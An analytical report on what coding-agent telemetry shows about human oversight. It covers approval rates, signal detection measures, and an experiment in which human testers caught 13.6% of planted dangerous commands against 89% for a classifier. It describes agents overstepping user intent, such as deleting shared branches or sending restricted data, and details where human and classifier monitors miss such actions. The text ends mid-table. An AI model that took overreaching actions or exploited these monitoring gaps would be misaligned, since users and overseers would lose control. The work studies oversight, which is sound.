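# What usage telemetry can and cannot reveal about the quality of human oversight

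## What do companies record about human oversight, and what would good oversight mean?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, by monitoring the system and intervening in it. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Oversight has become more urgent with the spread of agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running commands or editing files. Unlike a chatbot, whose mistakes have no effect until someone relies on them, an agent can delete a file before anyone has read its output.

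Companies that sell agents collect usage telemetry, which is an automatic record of what people do in a product, such as their clicks, timings and settings. A company can use these records to count how often people approve an agent's actions, refuse them or stop the agent. Several companies now publish such counts and draw conclusions from them about how well people supervise AI. How well the counts support those conclusions depends on what the products log and what good oversight means.

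### One session and its log

Coding agents are the best-documented case. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that developers run in a terminal or code editor. Anthropic's manual page *Monitoring* lists the events that Claude Code can export to organisations that want to collect its telemetry.

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test. Claude Code logs the request's time and length, but it logs the text only if the organisation has turned that on. The agent reads some files, which requires no approval, and then tries to run the test suite. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops and shows a permission prompt, a request for the user to approve a single action before the agent takes it. In an example from Anthropic's permissions guide, the prompt contains a short description, the command and four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this kind;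 yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. The developer can attach a comment to a plain yes or no. A "no" normally ends the agent's turn, but if it comes with a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and continues.

Each answer produces a decision event that records the tool's name, "accept" or "reject", and a source. The source distinguishes a one-time yes from a lasting one, and a "no" from a prompt that the user dismissed without answering. It is "config" when the software made the decision from its settings without asking anyone. No event records the prompt's appearance, though an optional tracing feature measures how long the agent waited for the answer. After the command runs, a result event records its duration and whether it succeeded.

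After a dozen permission prompts, a developer may press a key to turn on a form of auto-approve, which lets file edits go ahead without a prompt. Claude Code logs the change of mode, with the old setting, the new one and the trigger. The edits still generate "accept" events, now with the source "config", but the events don't show which rule or setting was responsible. A count of all "accept" events therefore mixes human decisions with automatic ones. Filtering by source helps, but in sessions that run through Anthropic's toolkit for programmers, an action that matches a saved approval is still labeled as a user's decision, even though no user made one that time.

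When a developer stops an agent while it is working, perhaps because it has set off in a wrong direction, the list of exported events has no separate entry for the interruption. If a permission prompt is open at the time, the log will contain a dismissed prompt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its agents, counts interruptions, so Anthropic can evidently identify them in its own data. A customer with only the exported events would have to infer them.

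At the end, the agent saves its work as a commit, a recorded change to the project's code. The telemetry counts the commit and the lines added and removed.

Sessions with this many human decisions are no longer standard. Anthropic has made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. In this mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user, and a session can run from request to commit without any routine approval prompts.

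Other products log similar data. OpenAI lets customers export user prompts, approval decisions and tool results from its coding agent Codex. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an approval policy that controls when Codex must stop and ask. GitHub reports how many code suggestions its assistant Copilot showed and what percentage users accepted.

### What leaves no trace

None of these events records whether the developer read the command before answering. Claude Code also counts active time. The counter's description mentions reading responses, but the user portion covers keyboard interactions, so a developer who studies a change for five minutes without typing is hard to distinguish from one who has left the desk.

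Telemetry records even less about what the developer understands, or about checking done outside the tool. The developer may open the changed files in another editor, try the program by hand, ask a colleague, or retype a bad line. Anthropic recommends allowing edits without asking for approval when people prefer to review them afterwards in an editor, so this is an intended way of working, but the list of telemetry events includes none for that later review.

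The design of the decision event leaves two further gaps. The event has no field for the reason behind a rejection, even when the developer typed one, and by default it records the tool but not the command. An auditor can see from the log that the developer approved a shell command at 14:32, but not whether the command listed a folder's contents or deleted the folder. An organisation can choose to log the commands too, but this reduces privacy because they may contain passwords and other secrets.

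### What counts as good oversight

In this report, good oversight means that reviewers catch important errors in time and act on them correctly, without rejecting much sound work. A reviewer is any person who can approve, reject, correct or stop what an AI system does, including an ordinary user.

An incident in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* illustrates each part of the definition. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", that is, to remove disused lines of development from a code project. The agent listed branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, when the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. That error matters, unlike a badly named variable. The reviewer also has to act before the command runs. File edits allow more time because a developer can usually restore an earlier version, but nobody can take back a password that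 an agent has sent to an outside server. The reviewer must also act correctly, since noticing the danger achieves little if they then approve a reworded version of the same command.

Refusing is not always the right action. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, counts a refusal or cancellation as a false alarm if no written rule has been broken. According to the paper, it is better to take the matter to the person whose decision it is.

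Gaube and colleagues set a broader standard, judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish three ways of doing so: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", in which people intervene on wrong outputs while relying on good ones. Reducing harm is surely the ultimate goal, but it is a flawed measure of reviewers because harm also falls when the model improves or a technical barrier contains the damage, whatever the reviewer does. The narrower definition covers only what reviewers themselves contribute.

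It also lends itself to counting. Every item that reaches a reviewer is either erroneous, meaning that it should be rejected or corrected, or sound. The reviewer either lets it pass or does not. That makes four outcomes:

| | The item is erroneous | The item is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer rejects or corrects it** | Caught error | False alarm |
| **Reviewer accepts it** | Escaped error | Correct acceptance |

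Three rates follow from the table.

- The error rate is the share of all items that are erroneous.
- The catch rate is the share of erroneous items that reviewers reject or correct: caught errors divided by caught plus escaped errors.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that reviewers wrongly reject: false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct acceptances.

In a hypothetical case, an agent proposes 200 actions, 10 of which are erroneous. The reviewer stops 6 of the erroneous actions and 19 of the 190 sound ones. The error rate is 5%, the catch rate 60% and the false-alarm rate 10%. Engineers often report the complement of the catch rate. For example, Anthropic's "false-negative rate" for its classifier is the fraction of dangerous actions that the classifier lets through.

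The catch rate needs the false-alarm rate beside it, since a reviewer who refuses everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* handles this with signal detection theory, a standard way of separating the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say "yes". Writing H for the catch rate and FA for the false-alarm rate, the paper computes

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA) and c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)],

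where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A larger d′ means that the reviewer separates erroneous from sound items better. The criterion c measures leaning, and a negative value indicates someone quick to reject. The reviewer in the example has a d′ of about 1.53 and a c of 0.51. A more suspicious colleague who stops 9 of the 10 errors, but also 152 of the 190 sound actions, has the higher catch rate and a d′ of only 0.44. Most of that colleague's extra catches come from refusing nearly everything.

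These rates give every error the same weight. A reviewer could catch nine trivial faults and miss the one deletion that ruins a week's work, and the catch rate would still be 90%. An evaluation therefore has to report serious errors separately.

### Present, active, effective

A person is present when they have the opportunity and authority to step in, and active when they do something, such as answering prompts, rejecting actions or stopping the agent. Whether they are effective depends on the outcomes in the table. To be effective, they have to intervene on the errors and mostly leave the rest alone.

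The presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, but people often infer one from the other. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Gaube and colleagues describe a worse possibility, an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

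Activity is a better sign of oversight than presence, but it can mislead in both directions. A developer who answers a hundred approval prompts in an afternoon is active but may be rubber-stamping, or approving changes without evaluating them. Another developer, who lets all edits through but reads the complete set of changes before committing them, catches more problems yet looks absent in the log.

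Long before there were AI agents, automation researchers studied why people who are present and active miss errors in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Two concepts from that field recur throughout the debate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Loss of vigilance is the fading of attention in someone who watches a system that seldom needs them. Mitchell and colleagues connect both to coding agents and cite an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skill and awareness decline, so that the operator is least prepared when intervention matters most. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that training overseers or showing them the system's confidence seems to help only inconsistently. Distrusting the system is not a solution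 either, because *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) observes that the alternative to automation bias can be people doing everything themselves.

### What companies conclude from the logs

Some published claims are about whether a human is involved at all. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy estimates how many of its customers' agent actions have a human involved in some way. Anthropic used an AI model to classify the actions from the surrounding text, and it treats the result as an upper bound because the model sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

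Other claims start from the approval rate, the share of items shown to reviewers that they accept. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that users approve so many permission prompts that many users must be clicking reflexively. The argument supports making auto mode the default, which replaces most of those prompts with the classifier. GitHub interprets a similar measure favorably, telling customers that a rising acceptance rate for code suggestions "suggests increasing trust and usefulness". The two rates measure different decisions, though, since approving a permission prompt allows an action, while accepting a code suggestion only means that the user wants the text.

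Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than new users and also interrupt the agent more often, and it concluded that this "indicates some form of active monitoring". In a footnote, it gives less favourable possible explanations, including that experienced users may take on harder tasks and that the product's default settings push beginners towards approving each step. The term "interruption" can also mislead, because Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, uses it for a prompt that disturbs the user and presents the small number of them as an achievement.

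Based on its interpretation, Anthropic also advises against policies that would require humans to approve every action. It says such rules create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and it wants the focus to be on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively.

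## Why can a log of decisions not show how many errors were missed?

A log of approvals and rejections records how many items a reviewer accepted and how many they rejected, which are the row totals of the four-outcome table. It does not record how many of the items were erroneous, so it cannot give the column totals or the catch rate, which depends on them.

### One equation, three unknowns

Let π stand for the error rate, h for the catch rate, f for the false-alarm rate and R for the rejection rate, the share of all items that the reviewer rejects or corrects. A share π of the items is erroneous, and the reviewer rejects a fraction h of those, which contributes πh to the total. The remaining share, 1 − π, is sound, and the reviewer rejects a fraction f of it, which contributes (1 − π)f. Therefore

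R = πh + (1 − π)f.

The log supplies R. A longer log gives a more precise R, but it still leaves three unknowns in one equation.

Epidemiologists use the same equation when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, point out that the equation has three parameters, but the data provide only one piece of information, the share of subjects who test positive. Researchers often ignore this problem. Lewis and Torgerson cite a review of 69 prevalence studies that had no reliable reference test, and none estimated the true prevalence or indicated how accurate its tests were.

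Suppose a log contains 1,000 permission prompts and 30 rejections. Very different situations could have produced it:

| Reviewer | Bad items | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Indifferent, rejects 3% at random | 30 | about 1 | about 29 | about 29 |
| Never wrong to reject, but misses most errors | 100 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Catches everything, but is easily alarmed | 5 | 5 | 0 | 25 |

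The perfect reviewer and the indifferent one leave the same totals after reviewing the same 30 bad items, even though the perfect reviewer catches them all and the indifferent one misses about 29. For the indifferent reviewer, h equals f, so R equals both of them whatever π is. An agent could therefore become ten times more error-prone without changing this reviewer's log. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) makes the corresponding point about medical tests. If a test is as likely to be positive for healthy people as for sick ones, the number of positives carries no information about the disease.

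The observed rejection rate R is a weighted average of the catch rate h and the false-alarm rate f, so it lies between them. If the reviewer does better than chance, h is at least R and f is at most R. With 30 rejections in 1,000 decisions, the false-alarm rate is then no higher than 3%, but the catch rate could be anything from 3% to 100%. A low rejection rate is therefore decent evidence that a reviewer blocks little sound work, but very weak evidence about how many errors the reviewer misses.

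### What a known error rate or an audit adds

If an auditor knows π from elsewhere, the equation gives a ceiling. Caught errors cannot outnumber rejections, so πh ≤ R, and

h ≤ R/π.

If there were 100 bad items among the 1,000 prompts, 30 rejections could have caught no more than 30% of them, even if every rejection was correct. This limit is only useful when there are more bad items than rejections. With 30 bad items or fewer, the rejections could have caught all of them.

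Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the extreme case of this bound to human review of AI security tools, arguing that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This inference is sound only if the log is long. An agent with an error rate of 1% has about a 60% chance of making no errors in 50 actions, so the operator may have had nothing to override. Ghanem also proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. An override rate far below the error rate would suggest that the operator missed errors, but matching rates would not show that the operator caught them, since the indifferent reviewer in the table rejects 3% of prompts when exactly 3% are bad.

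An audit of the rejected items adds more. Suppose the auditor re-examines the rejections and finds that a share p of them was justified. Caught errors then make up Rp of all items, and dividing by the error rate gives

h = Rp/π.

If 24 of the 30 rejections were justified, p is 0.8 and the other 6 were false alarms. The false-alarm rate is then less than 1% whether there were 30 errors (6 out of 970 sound items) or 100 (6 out of 900). The catch rate still varies widely with the number of errors, from 80% with 30 errors to 60% with 40 and 24% with 100.

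The share p does not measure the reviewer's skill, either. Lewis and Torgerson describe a British farm with 118 cattle, where an estimated 0.96% of the herd had bovine tuberculosis. A blood test detects 90.9% of infected animals and clears 96.5% of healthy ones, yet an animal that tests positive there has only a 20% chance of being infected, because healthy animals far outnumber infected ones. Similarly, a good reviewer of a very reliable agent may be wrong in most of their rejections.

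A company can compare two reviewers' catch rates without knowing the error rate, π. If it assigns items to them at random and audits the rejections of both, π is the same for each reviewer and cancels out of the ratio of their catch rates. A reviewer with 24 justified rejections per 1,000 items therefore has twice the catch rate of a colleague with 12. The company cannot tell from the audit whether the two rates are 80% and 40% or 10% and 5%.

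### Why the error rate is the hard part

Finding π requires finding the errors that nobody caught, which are among the approved items. Someone has to review at least a sample of the approvals again, and in our example there are 32 times as many approvals as rejections. Judging them is often difficult. In the branch-deletion incident, for instance, an outside auditor may have no way of knowing what the user meant.

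Borrowing an error rate from a benchmark or another company is risky. A product that asks for approval only for certain actions shows its users a selected set, which can have a much higher or lower error rate than the agent's work as a whole. Catch rates do not carry over well either. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy is specific to the population in which it was measured, and they advise considerable caution about manufacturers' own figures.

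An alternative is to measure h and f and solve the equation for the error rate:

π = (R − f)/(h − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published by two epidemiologists in 1978. Researchers can measure h directly by planting known errors for reviewers to find. Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each session of an experiment with paid testers, who caught 13.6% of them. When rejections are rare, though, an uncertainty of a few percentage points in f, the false-alarm rate, can change the estimate greatly. If R = 3% and h = 60%, the estimated error rate is 5% when f is zero, 1.7% when f is 2%, and zero when f is 3%.

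Edwards and colleagues give a real example of this. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's known mistakes lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. The standard error of that estimate was 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

In principle, repeated review makes it possible to estimate π without knowing which items are really errors. Lewis and Torgerson explain that three tests on the same subjects produce seven independent counts, enough to estimate seven unknowns: the prevalence and two accuracy figures for each test. Three reviewers who each judge every item would likewise produce enough counts to estimate π. But the calculation assumes that their mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for people who find the same things difficult.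 If 20 of 100 errors are obvious and 80 are subtle, all three reviewers may catch the 20 and miss the 80. The calculation would then return 20 errors and a perfect catch rate. Ghanem recalls a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

### Ability and readiness to reject

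A rising rejection rate could mean either that reviewers have become better at spotting errors or that they have become more suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory, the source of the measures d′ and c, distinguishes between these two changes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed the theory as a framework for studying how people detect inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

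The theory assumes that each item seems wrong to the reviewer to some degree. Erroneous items seem more wrong on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, so some safe commands look more alarming than some dangerous ones. The reviewer rejects every item that seems more wrong than a set threshold. d′ is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. The criterion c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a lower c means the reviewer rejects more readily.

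The following figures come from this model, for 1,000 items of which 50 are erroneous:

| d′ | c | Rejections | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 47 | 25 | 22 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 193 | 42 | 151 |
| 2.5 | 0.9 | 47 | 32 | 15 |

In the first three rows, the reviewer's ability is constant, and the rejection rate quadruples only because the threshold for rejecting changes. The extra rejections catch 17 more errors but also include 129 more false alarms. The reviewer in the last row is more able and catches 7 more errors than the reviewer in the first row with the same number of rejections. Someone who tracked only the rejection rate would notice the change in threshold but miss this difference in ability.

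*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) produced such a shift experimentally, with AI models as the reviewers. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's criteria, and the researchers varied how much detail each recommendation included about its own checking. When recommendations went from no account of checking to a detailed one, the false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60% and c fell from −0.94 to −1.59, while d′ changed little, from 2.42 to 2.66. The overall rejection rate rose from about 69% to about 80%, and almost all of the additional rejections were of correct work. The experiment could hardly have detected an improvement in ability, because the models caught over 99% of the errors in every condition, but it does show that rejections can increase without one.

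People's thresholds can also shift. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether sets of words contained a particular theme. Some of them had advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The advice made people more willing to say the theme was present, lowering their threshold, c, by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with people working alone. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge had no effect on c. The task was to find themes rather than to catch the AI's mistakes, so the result is only indirect evidence about oversight.

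A real gain in ability raises the catch rate without raising the false-alarm rate. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested AI code reviewers in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* and found that giving them structured but unchecked evidence increased both catches and wrongful rejections. When they chose the better of two evidence formats for each reviewer, five out of six improved on both rates. They also tried an automated check that caught 76% of the faulty changes but wrongly rejected 66% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of only about 0.3.

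There is no single correct threshold to hold reviewers to. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the formula for the best one. The reviewer should reject when the evidence is at least β* times likelier to come from an erroneous item than from a sound one, where

β* = [(1 − π)/π] × [(V_CR + C_FA)/(V_H + C_M)].

Here V_CR and V_H are the values of correctly accepting a sound item and of catching an error, and C_FA and C_M are the losses from a false alarm and a miss. If the stakes on both sides are equal and 5% of items are erroneous, β* is 19, and a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who follows this rule catches only 32% of the errors. If the agent improves and the error rate drops to 1%, the reviewer catches 10% under the same rule. A reviewer can therefore reasonably let a larger share of errors through as an agent gets better. If errors matter 19 times as much as false alarms,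 the best policy at a 5% error rate is the third row of the table, with 193 rejections.

Differences between reviewers are just as hard to interpret. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, examines how radiologists diagnose pneumonia, a task in which rates vary widely between doctors. In the paper's model, radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false diagnosis, so it makes sense for less skilled ones to diagnose pneumonia more readily. A high rate of positive diagnoses may therefore be a sign of low skill. Skill explained 39% of the variation in the doctors' decisions. According to a summary by SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, the research covered more than 4 million potential cases, and skill explained nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

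### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Counting the approved actions that later cause trouble does not reliably show how many errors were missed, because the reviewer's decision affects which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this problem using the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released them, and the defendants whom judges release are not a random sample.

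A rejected command never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have done damage. Approved commands do run, so missed errors can in principle be observed, but someone has to notice the damage and trace it back to the approval. A command that deletes the wrong folder still appears in the log as a success. People mostly discover the conspicuous errors, and a team that tests its software thoroughly will find more of the errors it approved than a careless team that catches the same share of errors at approval.

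One partial remedy is contraction, a method from Lakkaraju and colleagues that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Lenient judges release more people, so more outcomes can be observed. The method takes the cases they released, has an algorithm turn down the riskiest until it is as strict as a harsher judge, and compares failures among those who remain with failures among the people the harsher judge released. This works if lenient and strict judges see similar cases. Developers who approve everything may well be working on different projects from those who check each command, so their outcomes are a poor substitute for the missing ones.

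Another approach fills in missing outcomes wherever experts consistently make the same decision. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) does this only where the consistency is believed to come from expertise. Reviewers who all click "yes" are also consistent, so consistency alone does not show expertise. The problem is worse when the decision-maker saw information missing from the data, as a developer does when the log records only the name of a tool. For that case, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible answers rather than a single one. An exact answer requires also assuming that items with similar records are equally likely to be errors whether or not anyone saw the outcome, and that every kind of item has some chance of having its outcome seen. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing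 evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, still treats selective labels as the core difficulty in judging AI systems from data on human decisions.

### Averages that move by themselves

Companies usually publish averages over many users, tasks and models. These averages can change because the mix has changed, even if nobody's judgement has.

In the simplest case, new users change the average rejection rate while existing users behave as before. Suppose cautious users reject 6% of prompts and relaxed users 2%, and each group answers 500 prompts a month. The average is 4%. If new relaxed users then add 1,000 prompts a month, it falls to 3%.

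Changes in which prompts reach the reviewer have a similar effect. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 prompts in the earlier example were requests to run tests, which the user always approved. Once the user saves a lasting approval for tests, the same 30 rejections come out of 400 prompts, and the rejection rate rises from 3% to 7.5%. Experienced users also turn on auto-approve more often, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) also notes, so beginners may account for a growing share of the remaining manual decisions.

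A better model can also lower the rejection rate, because it lowers π, the share of items that are erroneous. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1% rejects about 4% of items when 5% are erroneous. If a new model halves the errors and the reviewer's catch and false-alarm rates stay the same, the rejection rate drops to about 2.5%. On a chart, this drop looks the same as one caused by declining vigilance.

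Following the same people over time removes part of the problem. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier and later reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. An influx of lenient newcomers can't explain the rise, since the reviewers were the same. Nor can a few prolific reviewers, since giving each reviewer equal weight produced almost the same rise, from 30.5% to 36.6%.

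A change in the mix of agents might still explain some of the rise in approvals. Early approval rates ranged from 28.1% for GitHub's Copilot to 39.8% for Cursor. If those differences came from the agents rather than their reviewers, a shift toward agents with higher approval rates would raise the average without any change in reviewers' standards. The agents also received updates during the study. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code over time, and that the rise in approvals would be rational if the code improved.

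## What does a high approval rate show?

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August, when it announced that auto mode would become the default, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. In the same article, it reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of permission prompts.

Anthropic infers that many users click "yes" by reflex. This may well be right, but Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Perfectly careful reviewers could produce the same approval rate, as in the earlier example of 30 rejections in 1,000 prompts.

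### Other routes to 97%

Routine prompts were common. According to Anthropic's March launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings at the time required approval for every file write and shell command. An agent that created a file, ran the tests and listed a folder therefore produced three prompts, and a user would rarely have reason to refuse any of them.

A reviewer can approve nearly every request and still be checking them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an AI reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can affect, and the reviewer decides on requests to act outside it. In OpenAI's internal use, it approves about 99% of these requests, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users. But in OpenAI's tests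 on synthetic cases where the agent overstepped what the user wanted, it denied 90.3%. Both figures can be true because real requests seldom overstep. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, so these results aren't evidence that developers check as carefully, but they do show that a high approval rate alone can't establish that someone is approving requests reflexively.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. The share of rejected prompts more than halved in under five months, which is consistent with growing fatigue. But over the same months, Anthropic released newer models, some users moved to auto mode, and more users created rules that suppress prompts. Anthropic also doesn't define either figure precisely enough to show that they measure the same thing.

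The rejected plans show that Claude Code's users do reject some of what the agent proposes, but approving a plan is a different decision from approving a command. A plan sets out how the agent will do a whole task. A developer may reject it even when the agent has made no error, because they prefer another software library or because reading the plan made them realise they had asked for the wrong thing. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting a single action and rejecting an entire approach.

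Changes of goal probably explain only a small part of the 39%. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions with coding agents and used an AI model to classify users' behaviour. Users changed their goals in only 5% to 8% of sessions. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and corrects the details. Some of those corrections fix errors, and others are a matter of taste.

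A plan also combines many decisions. Suppose it contains 16 independent choices and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each. The chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. A reviewer with constant standards would then reject 3% of single commands and about 39% of plans.

### What users say they read

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered the questions about permissions and could choose several answers. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

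If those answers are accurate, many people approve routine-looking commands with little thought and save their attention for ones that look risky. Reflexive approval would then do little harm, as long as dangerous commands look dangerous.

Approval prompts often don't give developers the information they need to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that uninformative approval prompts played a part in 31 of them. The prompts showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks ordinary, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, so a developer who reads the whole prompt may still approve a destructive action.

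An experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much depends on what the prompt shows. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which violated a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, but the agent built the file several steps earlier from raw invoice data, and the user had said the auditor should receive only totals.

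With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, even though their median decision took 16 seconds. The figure fell to 43.3% when the prompt included the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. A fourth design presented the same facts as that log but connected them into a statement of what the action would do. Participants approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests with this design, though the difference from the third design could be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the fourth design.

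### The August 2026 experiment

Anthropic had better evidence than the approval rate. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, since only the text had changed.

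The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands (143 − 6), and neither stopped 110 (1,053 − 137 − 6 − 800).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
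|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers and the classifier missed many of the same commands, which limits the benefit of using both checks. If their misses were unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, but they caught only 6. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. Six cases are few, but they suggest that the commands the classifier missed were also harder than average for people.

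The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers' approval rate would have shown almost none of this. Suppose each tester answered 50 prompts, one of them planted, and approved the other 49. The approval rate would be 98% if every tester caught the planted command and 100% if none did. The actual catch rate of 13.6% gives an approval rate of 99.7%, and a drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5% would raise the approval rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

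In real use, users reject 3% of prompts. If they caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, and never refused a harmless one, 22% of all prompts would have to be dangerous, which is hard to believe. Either real users catch a much larger share than the testers did, or most of their rejections have nothing to do with danger, as when a developer says "no" to redirect the agent.

### Would developers do better on their own projects?

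With 1,053 testers, the catch rate is between about 12% and 16%, allowing only for sampling error. How well that rate applies to other people and other work is much less certain.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. They may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and several interviewees said they paid less attention there. Developers protecting their own work might therefore catch more dangerous commands. But the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have helped them catch more. It is also unclear how experienced they were, because the article calls them professional testers while the caption of a chart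 by Anthropic calls them "paid developers".

Because each tester saw only one planted command, the result can't show whether one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, or whether everyone reads about one prompt in seven. An employer would deal with the first by choosing reviewers and with the second by changing the prompts. The decline over a session is also ambiguous. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Repetition probably does reduce attention, but the experiment could not compare the same person early and late in a session.

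Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in the experiment. The testers' d′, which measures how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones, would be about 1.2 if they refused 1% of the harmless prompts and zero if they refused 13.6%. The classifier's false alarms are known only from separate tests that Anthropic published in March. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, all of which Anthropic counted as benign. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

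That weakness matters because people have an advantage there, since they know what they meant. A clearly dangerous command is the kind of error the classifier is designed to block. An experiment with errors that only the user could recognise, such as deleting the wrong one of two similar branches, might have produced a smaller gap. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was testing a product it was about to make the default. To its credit, it published the counts needed to calculate the overlap, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

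Other experiments have found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without professional software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of those the task required.

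| Experiment | Bad items | Bad items stopped | Sound items allowed | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
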